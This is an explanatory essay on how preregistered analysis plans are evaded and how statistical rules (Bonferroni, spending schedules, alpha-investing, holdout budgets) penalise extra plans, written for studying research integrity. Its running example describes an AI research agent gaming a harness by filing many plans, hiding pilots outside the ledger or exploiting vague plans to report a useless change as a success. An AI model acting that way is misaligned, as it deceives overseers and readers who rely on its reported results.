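# How locked analysis plans are evaded: several registrations, unreported pilots and loose plans, from human studies to automated experiments

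## What a locked plan promises and three ways around it

Preregistration means filing a dated record of a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers adopted it early. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries. Psychology and neighbouring fields adopted it later, after replication projects cast doubt on much of their published work. Vaccaro (2026) reports in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that in the best known of these projects, 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant result, compared with 36% of the replications. The Open Science Framework, a site where researchers deposit plans and data, held 38 preregistrations in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019, according to Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) in *Ensuring the quality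 and specificity of preregistrations*.

A locked plan is an analysis plan that nobody can change after it is filed. A registry can enforce the lock, and so can a program, which matters now that AI agents (language models that act through software, for instance by running code) carry out experiments by themselves. The lock stops anyone from rewriting the plan to suit the results, but researchers have found several ways to get the same advantage without changing the plan.

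### What the plan protects

Any two groups of people will differ a little on any measure, even if neither received a drug. If one group did receive a drug, a p-value expresses how unusual the observed difference would be if the drug did nothing. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. The model often contains a null hypothesis, such as "the drug has no effect", and a small p-value means that the data fit the model poorly. Many readers mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

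By convention, researchers in many fields announce an effect when p is 0.05 or less. When there is in fact no effect, a correctly built test produces such a value one time in twenty. That 5% is the test's false-positive rate, the share of tests that report an effect when there is none. (The share of published findings that are wrong is another matter, since it also depends on how many true ideas people test.)

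The 5% false-positive rate holds for a single test that the researcher picked without regard to the data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how much the rate rises when researchers pick the test after seeing the data. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and then truthfully reported that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). They could get this impossible effect because they were free to choose when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop, which measures to compare and what to adjust for. They call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. In their simulations, with no effect present, a researcher free to choose between two outcome measures or their average got a significant result 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 60.7%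 when the researcher could also add participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions.

P-hacking means varying these choices until a result is significant. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) credits the term to Simmons and colleagues and says that in all its forms, researchers run more analyses than they report, and report the significant ones. Wasserstein and Lazar's account is broader. It covers even a single test if the results guided the choice of what to present and the reader doesn't know it. A researcher who plots the data, notices two odd points, drops them and runs one test has the same problem if she would have kept the points had they favored her hypothesis.

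Fixing the analysis in advance prevents this. Suppose there are *m* defensible analyses of one data set, with p-values p₁ to pₘ, and there is no effect. Each analysis then has a 5% chance of being significant (p ≤ 0.05). A researcher who chooses after seeing the results can report the smallest p-value, which has more than a 5% chance of being significant unless all *m* analyses always pass or fail together. A researcher who names analysis *j* in advance reports pⱼ, which has a 5% chance of being significant however large *m* is, because the data don't influence which analysis is reported. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, call these two situations postdiction and prediction, and trace the problem to mistaking one for the other.

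*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, reviews 17 claimed benefits and concludes that a filed plan adds nothing to credibility once the data, the code and a clear rationale are open and the researchers have shown that their conclusions survive other reasonable analyses. In one of his examples, taken from a cartoon, a researcher claims that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, tests 20 colours, gets p = 0.023 for green and conceals the other 19. Rubin argues that anyone who opened the data file would see all 20 colours.

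Rubin is right that the arithmetic above requires only that the choice be independent of the data, not that anyone certify it. But outsiders cannot see whether the choice was independent, and a data file contains only what its owner left in it. Rubin himself accepts that the researcher could delete the other colours. A dated plan gives outsiders evidence about the choice.

### Three conditions, and what follows when one fails

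For a filed plan to carry the 5% over to the published result, three things have to be true:

1. The plan is the only one its author filed for the question, or the author reports them all.
2. The author had not seen the outcome, or a preview of it, when filing.
3. The plan permits one analysis.

Bakker and colleagues list similar key features of preregistration: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan before they observe the outcomes, and report every planned analysis. A timestamp shows only that a certain text existed on a certain day, not that the researchers did any of these things.

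One way around a locked plan is multiple registration, in which a researcher files several similar plans, runs them and reports only one that succeeded. Each plan was filed before its data existed and was followed exactly, so a reader who looks up the reported plan finds nothing wrong and has no particular reason to search for the others.

A researcher who has already seen some results can evade the plan through an unreported pilot, a trial run made before filing and left out of the paper. Pilots are normal and mostly useful, since researchers need to know that the equipment works and that participants understand the questions. If the main study then collects entirely new data, the pilot only helps the researcher decide where to look, and the final test keeps its 5% false-positive rate. The test is compromised when something carries over, for instance when the researcher counts the pilot's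 participants again in the main sample. In the extreme case, the researcher finishes the experiment, files a plan that "predicts" what it found, and presents the old data as new. This is called PARKing, preregistering after the results are known. Xiao's *PARKing*, an entry in a glossary of research practices, classes it as a questionable practice or even as misconduct.

A loose plan is worded so that it permits several different analyses, and the researcher can choose one later without extra filings or an early look at the data. Bakker and colleagues give the example of a plan to "use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", which doesn't specify which of the scale's items count, how to combine them into a score or how to handle missing answers. They ask for plans that are specific (detailed about every phase of the study), precise (open to one interpretation) and exhaustive (explicit that the researcher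 will do nothing else). This is demanding, because the researcher has to write the plan before the data exist.

All three are forms of plan-shopping, in which someone who has seen results chooses which plan, or which reading of a plan, to present as *the* plan. With a pilot, the researcher makes this choice just before filing, among ideas whose results they already have. Plan-shopping is p-hacking at the level of plans, and the arithmetic of the smallest p-value is the same for a set of plans as for a set of analyses.

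Similar evasion happens in machine learning, where no registry is involved. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a simple random search that seemed to beat two established tools for automatic model-building, FLAML and AutoGluon, across 513 data sets, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The search had reported the best of dozens of evaluations on the test data, while the other tools reported one each, and it had also exceeded its time budget. When the researchers corrected the protocol and re-ran a subset, the search no longer differed significantly from either tool. A tiny p-value can rule out luck as the explanation for a difference, but it doesn't protect against an unfair comparison like this one.

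### Yamada's account

*How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) described much of this while preregistration was still spreading. Yamada calls multiple registration *overissuing*. A researcher preregisters many experiments under extremely similar conditions and reports only the successes. Editors and reviewers can hardly discover this because they do not know everything that a researcher has registered. Yamada also coined the term PARKing. He adds selective reporting, in which researchers leave out data that contradict the hypothesis, and *infinite re-experimenting*, in which they repeat the same experiment until they get the data they want and then report that round.

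Infinite re-experimenting fits the three conditions a little awkwardly. The plan may be single, early and carefully worded, but it usually doesn't specify which run counts, so it is probably best seen as a loose plan. A clause requiring the author to report the first run would forbid the practice, though it might not prevent it. Yamada's list does not include vague wording in general.

Making up data would be easier than any of these methods, but Yamada argues that it is riskier. Fabrication is clear misconduct and carries punishment, whereas most of these methods only stretch ordinary habits. Someone with a finished questionnaire study and a drafted manuscript could register its introduction and method sections as a plan and recreate the spreadsheet afterwards. Sharing the raw data would not expose this, because anyone can forge a file's date by changing the computer's clock.

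These methods waste data, because the researcher discards whatever does not fit, and data cost money. Yamada therefore expected the methods to be easiest for laboratories with abundant funds to use, and he feared a Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the rich getting richer. He was worried about fairness, but the expense also limits how often researchers can use the methods, since few can afford to recruit and pay a new sample of people for each of twenty attempts.

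### When a program holds the lock

Yamada also wrote that nobody could completely prevent selective reporting and re-experimenting unless third parties managed all the data from the experiments. That would be hard for a psychology department to arrange, but software can do it for experiments that run entirely on a computer.

The software is a harness, a word *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses for the whole execution system around a model. This system determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it keeps its state and when checks run. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that ordinary code should verify the facts and run the sensitive parts, because a language model with no good way to meet a request tends to produce whatever seems to satisfy it, true or not. In research, the agent proposes a plan but does not score the results. The harness takes the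 plan, controls the agent's access to data, runs the analysis and records the outcome.

The records go into a ledger, an append-only list of every plan, run and result. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes one from an open-source system that tests trading ideas, which also records refusals and crashes. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, and even a small edit almost certainly changes the hash (*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, 2026). If someone edits, removes or reorders an old entry, later hashes stop matching, and Zhang's program shuts down the campaign, the series of trials it was running under one frozen set of rules.

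This is a much stronger lock than a dated web form, but a matching hash shows only that a given version of a plan is the registered one. It doesn't show whether the agent registered fifteen others, or whether somebody tried the idea beforehand on a machine outside the harness. The ledger does supply the count that Yamada's editors and reviewers lacked, at least for plans filed inside one harness.

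Vaccaro observes that recruitment, payment and ethics review used to put "natural friction" on any search through designs. Replacing human participants with language models removes that friction, since another run takes seconds and costs pennies. She quotes a 2023 paper by Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro argues that such quick, cheap experiments make a locked plan more necessary, because the plan must now supply the friction.

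That seems right when plans are scarce. But an agent can write fifty plans about as easily as one, and if filing is free, it doesn't slow the agent down either. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can explore widely first and register only the pipeline that worked. Her template asks them to disclose their pilots, though she accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form. Anyone with a spare machine now has the advantage that Yamada expected rich laboratories to have.

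### A change that does nothing

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, as Zhang describes it, an agent works all night on a training recipe, the script and settings by which a small language model learns. The agent repeatedly edits the script, runs a fixed five-minute job, and keeps the edit only if the validation score improved.

In this example, the agent works inside a harness that requires a proper test. The agent proposes one change and files a plan. The harness trains ten models on the old recipe and ten on the new one, scores all twenty on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) and runs a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. If p is 0.05 or less, the agent may report that the change raises accuracy. The change's true effect is zero, meaning that the two recipes are equally accurate on average over all possible runs, so every reported success is a false positive.

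The scores will still differ, because training involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, and a new seed gives a somewhat different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points it had allowed for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times and estimated that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

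Comparing the recipes over ten seeds each is more reliable than using one seed each. Suppose accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is mild by those standards. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.45 points, and the new recipe needs a lead of roughly 0.8 points to pass. If the new recipe is no better, an agent with one honest plan will still get such a lead by luck one time in twenty.

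An agent trying to report a discovery could file sixteen plans for sixteen trivial variants of the change (such as warm-ups of 100, 110 and 120 steps) and report only the best. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this kind of step as selection under noise. In their model, if sixteen candidates are equally good and each has its own runs, the best-looking one overstates its gain by about 1.77 standard errors on average. Here that is 0.79 points, so the best-looking of sixteen useless changes would typically land right at the bar.

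Or the agent could train the twenty models first, outside the harness, find that seeds 1 to 20 favour the new recipe, and file a plan that names those seeds. The official run will closely match the pilot, since the same code with the same seeds gives nearly the same models. The agent could also file only the sentence "the change raises benchmark accuracy" and decide later whether to score the last saved version of each model or the best one, and whether to count crashed runs as zero or drop them.

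In each case the hashes match and the ledger is intact, but the compute time differs. At five minutes a run on one machine, sixteen plans take about 27 hours, the secret pilot takes 100 minutes, and reinterpreting the loose plan requires no training.

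## What each evasion does to the false-positive rate

Filing sixteen plans, running an unreported pilot and filing a vague plan each raise the agent's chance of reporting a useless change as a success. A short probability calculation gives the size of each increase.

### Filing several plans

One plan avoids a false positive 95% of the time. Suppose the agent files *k* plans and the harness trains twenty new models for each. The results are then independent, so the chance that all *k* plans fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. For any threshold α, the chance that at least one plan succeeds is

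1 − (1 − α)^k

At α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% with ten plans, 64% with twenty and 99% with a hundred. With sixteen plans, the agent gets one 56% of the time, which fits the earlier estimate that the best of sixteen useless changes falls right at the threshold.

The formula overstates the chance of at least one false positive when plans share data, because their false positives tend to occur together. Suppose the harness compares every new variant with the same ten models trained on the old recipe. If those ten happen to score badly, all the variants look good. The comparisons share half their noise, so any two have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the chance of at least one false positive with and without shared data, for normally distributed scores with a known spread.

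| Plans filed | New models for every plan | Same ten old-recipe models for all plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 16 | 56% | 31% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% |

Simmons and colleagues note the same pattern for two outcome measures. If the measures correlate perfectly, the second adds nothing, and the false-positive rate rises as the correlation falls. But overlap can also raise the rate slightly. An agent could file one plan predicting that accuracy rises and another predicting that it falls, and test both on the same runs. The two plans can never both succeed, so the chance that one of them does is exactly 10%, against 9.75% for two independent plans. The chance can never exceed *k* times α.

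*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the same formula from a more general model. A researcher tries *m* analyses in turn and stops at the first significant one. After each failure, the researcher either publishes the null result, with probability *q*, or moves on to the next analysis. If *q* is zero, the false-positive rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m. If *q* is one half, the rate cannot rise above 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%, however many analyses are available. Publishing half of the null results therefore prevents most of the increase in false positives. In this model, preregistration brings the rate back to α by binding the researcher to a single analysis, which sixteen filings fail to do.

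The false-positive rate matters to a reader mainly because it affects how credible a reported success is. Suppose that one idea in ten is real and that the test detects a real effect 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 ideas with one plan each, 80 of the 100 real ones succeed and so do 45 of the 900 useless ones, so 64% of the successes are real. If every idea instead has twenty independent plans, practically all the real ones succeed, along with about 577 of the useless ones. A reported success then raises the probability that an idea is real only from 10% to 15%.

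### Hiding results that bear on the claim

Not every omission does this kind of harm. Rubin distinguishes biased from unbiased selective reporting with an analogy. A woman takes a pregnancy test and a drug test, both come back positive, and she reveals only the pregnancy. The drug result has no bearing on whether she is pregnant, so her selective reporting is unbiased. If she took 100 pregnancy tests, got one positive and concealed the 99 negatives, her reporting would be biased.

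Rubin takes the distinction further than many statisticians would. In the jelly bean example, he accepts that testing twenty colours undermines the claim that at least one colour is linked to acne, a joint hypothesis that a significant result for any colour would support. But he holds that the claim about green jelly beans alone keeps its 5% error rate, whether or not the researcher reports the other nineteen tests. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) applies this distinction to the argument of Simmons and colleagues and concludes that the inflation affects the joint hypothesis covering the whole study.

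The numbers above partly support Rubin. If an agent tests twenty unrelated ideas once each and announces only the successes, 64% of its announcements are real, the same share as if it had published everything. The share falls to 15% when the agent tests one idea twenty times. So the harm depends on whether the hidden plans tested the same claim the agent reports.

The 64%, however, assumes that a reader knows roughly how many of the agent's ideas are real, and the hidden failures are the best evidence about that. If all twenty ideas are worthless, every announced success is false, and nothing public would reveal this. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same claim. The sixteen plans for warm-ups of 100, 110 and 120 steps look like sixteen attempts to show that longer warm-ups help, but the agent can describe the successful one as a separate hypothesis about 110 steps. If the agent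 is allowed to decide this after seeing the results, it can use Rubin's distinction to justify what it has already done.

### Running a pilot first

The effect of a pilot depends on how much of its luck carries over into the official test.

**Separate data.** Suppose the agent tries the change on five seeds, likes the result and files one plan, and the harness then trains the old and new recipes on ten seeds that the agent has never used. A useless change still passes only 5% of the time, even if the agent chose it as the best of fifty pilots. Such pilots also weed out hopeless ideas, so a larger share of the ideas that reach the test have real effects. The harness has to retrain the old recipe too, because if it reuses the pilot's old-recipe models and those happened to score badly, the new recipe has an advantage in the official test.

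**A pilot that stays in the sample.** Suppose the pilot supplies half of the final data. The agent files a plan only if the pilot's z-score (the observed difference divided by its standard error) is above 1. It then collects the second half and tests all the data together with a one-sided test at 2.5%, which requires a z-score above 1.96.

Call the z-scores of the two halves z₁ and z₂. With no effect, each follows the standard normal distribution, and the z-score of the combined data is (z₁ + z₂)/√2. To pass, the sum z₁ + z₂ has to exceed 1.96 × √2, or 2.77. If the pilot scored *x*, the second half must therefore score above 2.77 − *x*. Averaging over all the pilots above 1 gives

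P(pass, given that the agent filed) = [∫ from 1 to ∞ of φ(x) · (1 − Φ(2.77 − x)) dx] / P(z₁ > 1) = 0.0202 / 0.1587 ≈ 0.127

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*y*) is the probability of a score below *y*. About 13% of the registered studies of useless changes pass a test that promises 2.5%.

Out of 1,000 useless ideas, 159 have a pilot above 1 and lead to a filing, and 20 of those pass. With no filtering, 25 of the 1,000 would have passed, so the 841 ideas that the agent dropped would have supplied only 5 more. Readers can roughly check the integral by hand. The average pilot above 1 scores 1.53, so the second half needs about 1.25, which a standard normal score exceeds 11% of the time. The luckiest pilots raise the average pass rate slightly, to 12.7%. At the 5% bar in the running example, the same procedure gives 36 passes out of 159 filings, or 23%.

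Keeping the pilot slightly lowers the number of false positives, from 25 to 20 per thousand ideas, because the agent drops some ideas that would have produced a false positive later. But the 841 abandoned pilots leave no record, and among the registered studies alone, the test gives a positive result five times as often as it should.

Simmons and colleagues simulated a similar practice. A researcher who tests 20 people per group and adds 10 more per group if the result is not significant gets a false positive 7.7% of the time. A researcher who starts with 10 per group and tests again after every additional person per group, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. They did not simulate deciding later whether the early data were a pilot or part of the experiment, but they list this among the omitted choices that may make their overall estimate too low.

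**A pilot that is already the result.** The official run adds no new data if it uses the same code and seeds as the pilot, or if the data are fixed, as with old share prices, a public survey or a saved set of model answers. An agent that filed a plan whenever the pilot scored above 1 would pass 25 times out of 159, or 16%, which is only a little more often than when half of the data are new. But an agent that knows the pilot score will also be the final score would wait for a pilot above 1.96, and every plan it filed would then pass.

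A useless change reaches the 5% significance threshold on only one set of seeds in twenty, so the agent tries set after set to find such a pilot. Its chance of finding one within *k* tries is again 1 − (1 − α)^k. Because these tries happen outside the harness, the ledger shows only a single plan that succeeded the first time.

An agent can also repeat the full cycle of running a pilot on separate data, registering a plan, testing it on fresh data and discarding the result if it fails. Each registered test still has a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance of at least one false positive follows the same formula, where *k* is the number of registered tests. If the changes being tested are useless, the pilots don't increase that chance.

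McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, model this cycle without the pilot. Their researcher collects a sample, tests it, and may then collect another and report the best result so far. They show that a researcher who gains more from a significant result than from an insignificant one does best to continue until a significant result arrives, unless a deadline, an empty budget or exhaustion ends the search first. They also point out that outsiders cannot detect this repeated sampling. A reviewer can re-analyse a data set, but has no access to samples that the researcher never mentioned.

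In this model the false-positive rate depends on how likely the researcher is to be able to finish one more attempt. Call that probability γ. A researcher who has finished at least one attempt eventually gets a false positive with probability

α / (1 − γ(1 − α))

If γ is 0.8, so that one attempt in five runs out of time or money, the rate is 21%. If γ is 0.99, it is 84%. (McCloskey and Michaillat use their model to derive a stricter threshold; these two values of γ are only illustrations.)

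### Leaving the plan open

The agent's vague sentence about benchmark accuracy left it free to choose which saved version of each model to score and how to treat crashed runs. Suppose it leaves three more questions open:

- whether a correct answer in the wrong format earns credit
- whether to keep benchmark questions that turn out to be ambiguous
- whether to compare means or medians

Each of the five questions has two defensible answers, so the sentence permits 2⁵ = 32 analyses. If these were 32 independent tests, the agent would find at least one significant result 81% of the time.

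The real figure is lower, because all 32 readings use the same twenty models. The simulation by Simmons and colleagues gives some idea of how much lower. Their researcher could test three versions of the outcome, stop at two different sample sizes, handle gender in three ways and compare the conditions in four ways, which makes 72 possible combinations. If these were independent tests, at least one would give a false positive 97.5% of the time. The simulated rate was 60.7%, about the same as for 18 independent tests. If the agent's 32 readings overlapped to the same degree, they would behave like eight independent tests and give a false positive about 34% of the time. This is a guess by analogy, since the overlap depends on which choices are open.

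*Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) reprints these results in a chart that shows how the choices add up. Each choice alone gives a false-positive rate between 7.7% and 12.6%. Flexible outcomes and sample size together give 14.4%, adding the options for gender raises this to 30.9%, and the freedom to drop a condition nearly doubles it. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, a researcher with all four freedoms in the original simulation got a false positive in 21.5% of samples.

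Simmons and colleagues give a full account of the Beatles experiment later in the same paper. They had 34 participants rather than 20, a third group who listened to a children's song, and a long list of survey questions, and they checked the results after roughly every ten people. Their significant result also depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. A loose plan such as "compare listeners' ages across songs, adjusting for family background" would have permitted the analysis they reported.

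Adjustments of this sort allow especially many readings, because a researcher with *K* optional background variables can choose among 2^K combinations. *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates* (2025) simulated experiments with no treatment effect in which the researcher picks the variables afterwards. The false-positive rate rose sharply with *K* in every configuration. The paper's remedy is to redraw the random assignment until the groups match closely on the background variables, which leaves less for any adjustment to change. The false-positive rate fell as the required match became closer, for every *K*.

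Some plans deliberately leave a choice open and supply a rule for making it, such as "adjust for model size if it correlates with accuracy". Rubin treats this as two potential tests, which a researcher can allow for by halving the significance threshold. He also argues that no allowance is needed if everyone understands the p-value to refer only to the path the researcher took. Either solution may be reasonable when a stated rule picks the path, but they don't help with the agent's vague sentence, where the agent picks the reading with the smallest p-value.

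### The price of a false positive

At a 5% threshold, a useless idea needs 20 fresh attempts on average to produce a false positive (1/0.05), and 14 attempts give slightly better than even odds of getting one. Suppose each attempt is a study that pays 100 participants $10 each. The average false positive then costs $20,000, not counting the researchers' time. With the one-dollar, half-minute experiment that Horton and colleagues described, it costs $20 and takes ten minutes.

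A well-known argument holds that researchers seldom hide whole studies because they would have to run too many to get their false positives. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that 19 out of 20 studies of a false idea fail, so a paper reporting four successful studies would require its authors to hide 76 failures. Nelson and colleagues note that a two-sided test accepts a difference in either direction. Half of the lucky results therefore point the wrong way, and four successes in the predicted direction take 160 studies on average. With p-hacking at the 61% rate, they take 13. Nelson and colleagues conclude that psychologists leave few failed studies unreported, but many failed analyses.

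| Goal | Attempts on average | At $1,000 an attempt | At $1 an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false positive, no p-hacking | 20 | $20,000 | $20 |
| Four in the predicted direction, no p-hacking | 160 | $160,000 | $160 |
| Four in the predicted direction, with p-hacking | 13 | $13,000 | $13 |

With human studies, p-hacking a four-study paper costs $147,000 less than repeating whole studies and hiding the failures, so hardly anyone would bother to hide studies instead. At a dollar a run, the difference is only $147. A locked, precise plan can still prevent p-hacking, but researchers can then afford to repeat the experiment until they get the result they want.

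Data Colada also argues that it is hard to keep believing in an effect when 19 out of 20 studies fail. That is a safeguard when researchers run each study themselves and see every failure. It is much weaker when a script runs overnight and shows them only the best result, because even an honest researcher may not know that there were 159 others.

In the running example each attempt takes 100 minutes of training, so 20 attempts take about 33 hours. Keeping a pilot in the sample reduces this somewhat. At the 5% threshold, the agent needs about 27 half-size pilots and four or five second halves for each false positive, which together use as much computing as 16 full attempts. The record also looks much better, because the ledger shows three or four failed plans for every success instead of the nineteen it would show if the agent honestly filed every attempt.

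### Choosing a design that is likely to succeed

All of these calculations treat the design of the experiment as given. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, argues that even a preregistration that leaves nothing open would not make a field's results reliable, because researchers can choose what to preregister. The argument's premises are that journals reward results that differ from what they have already published, and that results depend heavily on small decisions about design and analysis. Someone who knows a field well can therefore register the design most likely to give the desired answer, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking.

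His examples come mostly from medicine. A company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. Early trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab selected patients by a biomarker and reported large effects, while a later trial that excluded the patients most likely to benefit found no significant benefit. A trial of an older antihistamine that causes dry mouth can use a sugar pill as its placebo. A placebo that also caused dry mouth would make it harder for patients to guess which one they had received and could shrink the apparent effect. In statistics, ordinary least squares gives more weight to extreme observations than some alternatives do, so a researcher who expects the largest effect in extreme cases can choose it in advance.

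The best reply to Maziarz starts from his own concession that ideal preregistration keeps reported p-values accurate. None of these designs produces a false positive in the statistical sense. Trastuzumab did help the patients enrolled in the early trials, and the mistake arises only if someone extends the finding to everybody else. With the sugar pill, the two groups really do differ, though part of the difference may come from what the patients guessed. In both cases the plan states who could enrol or what the placebo was, so readers can object before there are any results to defend. Nelson and colleagues write that preregistrations "do not tie researchers' hands, but merely uncover readers' eyes". *Pre-registration is a Game Changer* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2021) compares preregistration with random assignment, which is also neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science.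 Random assignment cannot rescue an experiment that asks the wrong question, but few people would give it up for that reason.

Maziarz also considers a whole field, in which twenty teams honestly register and run the same study of a useless treatment. One false positive is expected among them. This is the *k*-plan formula with the plans spread over twenty teams, and a public registry largely solves the problem because a reader can find the other nineteen studies. Maziarz answers that the teams will not register the same study, because each has a reason to vary the design. The results then differ by more than chance, so counting successes and failures no longer settles whether the treatment works. That seems right, and locking individual plans cannot solve this problem.

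The reply also depends on readers recognising a favourable design. A doctor can judge a choice of placebo, but an agent's choice of benchmark is harder to judge because the plan names the benchmark without showing how the agent picked it. This hardly matters for the change that does nothing, since its effect is zero on every benchmark and a fresh test passes 5% of the time on any of them. But if a change helps on one benchmark and does slight harm on forty-nine others, an agent could find the one through pilots, register a single precise plan for it, pass on fresh seeds and report an improvement. Anyone who repeated the test on that benchmark would get the same result.

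## Rules that charge for each extra plan

A useful research agent has to try more than one idea, which it couldn't do if its harness refused a second plan. Statisticians and economists have worked out rules that allow many plans but attach a penalty to each one. Some rules require a stronger result from anyone who files more plans. Others charge money for each plan, so that a plan for a useless change loses money on average.

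### Dividing the error rate

The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of plans. With sixteen plans, each has to reach p ≤ 0.05/16, or about 0.003. The chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so sixteen plans that test useless changes produce a false positive at most 5% of the time, whether or not they share data.

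Stricter thresholds reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A test that detects some real improvement 80% of the time at the 5% threshold detects it 40% of the time at the threshold for sixteen plans, and 21% of the time at the threshold for a hundred. More data restores the power, and the amount needed for each plan grows slowly as plans are added. To return to 80%, each plan needs 2.1 times as many runs with sixteen plans, 2.8 times as many with a hundred, and 3.6 times as many with a thousand. In the running example, the harness would train 21 models on each recipe instead of ten.

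Bonferroni requires the number of plans in advance, and an agent that works through the night doesn't know how many ideas it will have. A spending schedule solves this with a series of thresholds that add up to 5% however long the series runs. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, one such schedule gives plan *j* the threshold

α_j = 0.05 × 6/(π²j²)

| Plan | Threshold | Power with the original number of runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
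|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 73% | 1.2 times as many |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 52% | 1.7 times |
| 10th | 0.0003 | 17% | 2.9 times |
| 100th | 0.000003 | 2% | 4.7 times |

The agent therefore does best to file its most promising ideas first. Other schedules fall more slowly, but all of them must shrink because the total is finite.

Both rules depend on an accurate count of each agent's plans. If an agent files sixteen plans but reports only four, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125 and the chance of a false positive is 18%. Under the schedule, if an agent registers under sixteen names, each plan is treated as a first plan and the chance of a false positive is 39%. A single ledger can supply the count only if someone knows which filings come from the same agent. Neither rule does much about a hidden pilot that reuses the official seeds. The agent files one plan, which is held to the first-plan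 threshold, and needs about 33 secret tries on average instead of 20. A loose plan with 32 readings should count as 32 plans, but its wording is so vague that nobody knows what number to divide by.

Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, propose a correction for analyses that a researcher adds after seeing the data. The researcher states the condition that led to the extra analysis, and the correction measures how unusual the result is among data sets that meet that condition. Suppose a researcher reports an extra one-sided test only because it reached p ≤ 0.05. If there is no effect, one in five such results has a p-value of 0.01 or less, so the correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.2. A corrected p-value of 0.05 requires an original p-value of 0.0025.

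By the same reasoning, a pilot that stays in the sample requires a stricter threshold. In the earlier example, the agent filed a plan only if the pilot's z-score was above 1, and 13% of its registered studies of useless changes then passed a test meant to pass only 2.5% of them. If the agent declares that condition, raising the threshold for the combined data from 1.96 to about 2.63 brings the rate back to 2.5%. A pilot on separate data needs no correction, as Sarfati and Vilfort also point out. However, their method is for truth-seeking researchers, and an agent that hides its pilot will not declare the condition either.

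### Earning the budget back

Spending schedules work badly for an agent with many good ideas, because its hundredth idea faces a nearly impossible test even if the first 99 succeeded. Alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, adds to the agent's budget when it makes a discovery. The agent starts with a budget of, say, 0.05 and chooses a threshold α for each test. A failed test reduces the budget by α/(1 − α), and a successful one adds up to 0.05. At a threshold of 0.01, each failure reduces the budget by slightly more than 0.01, so four failures and a fifth at a slightly stricter threshold use it up. A success on any of those tests would refill it.

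Alpha-investing gives a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni. It limits the expected number of false discoveries to about 5% of the expected number of discoveries, plus a small starting allowance, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of making any false discovery. An agent can exploit the difference by filing plans to test claims that everyone already knows are true. A plan to test whether a model trained for the full five minutes beats one trained for ten seconds will succeed, and that success adds enough to the agent's error budget for several tests of warm-up variants. The guarantee still holds, since the obvious truths count as discoveries too, but it is of little use to a reader who cares only about the warm-up claims. Hidden pilots do more damage here than under Bonferroni, because a plan whose result the agent has already seen is certain to succeed and also adds to the budget for the next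 few tests.

### Rationing access to the test data

These rules work best when every plan gets fresh data. If all the plans use one fixed test set, the agent learns something about that set from every score and can write the next plan to fit it. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of plans filed is then not enough, because the agent might have filed different plans if the earlier scores had been different.

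*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) limits what an analyst can learn from holdout data. The analyst can use a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how accurate a given model is, the program computes the answer on both sets. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training answer, which the analyst could have computed alone. If they differ by more than a threshold, probably because the analyst has fitted a quirk of the training set, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget *B*. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

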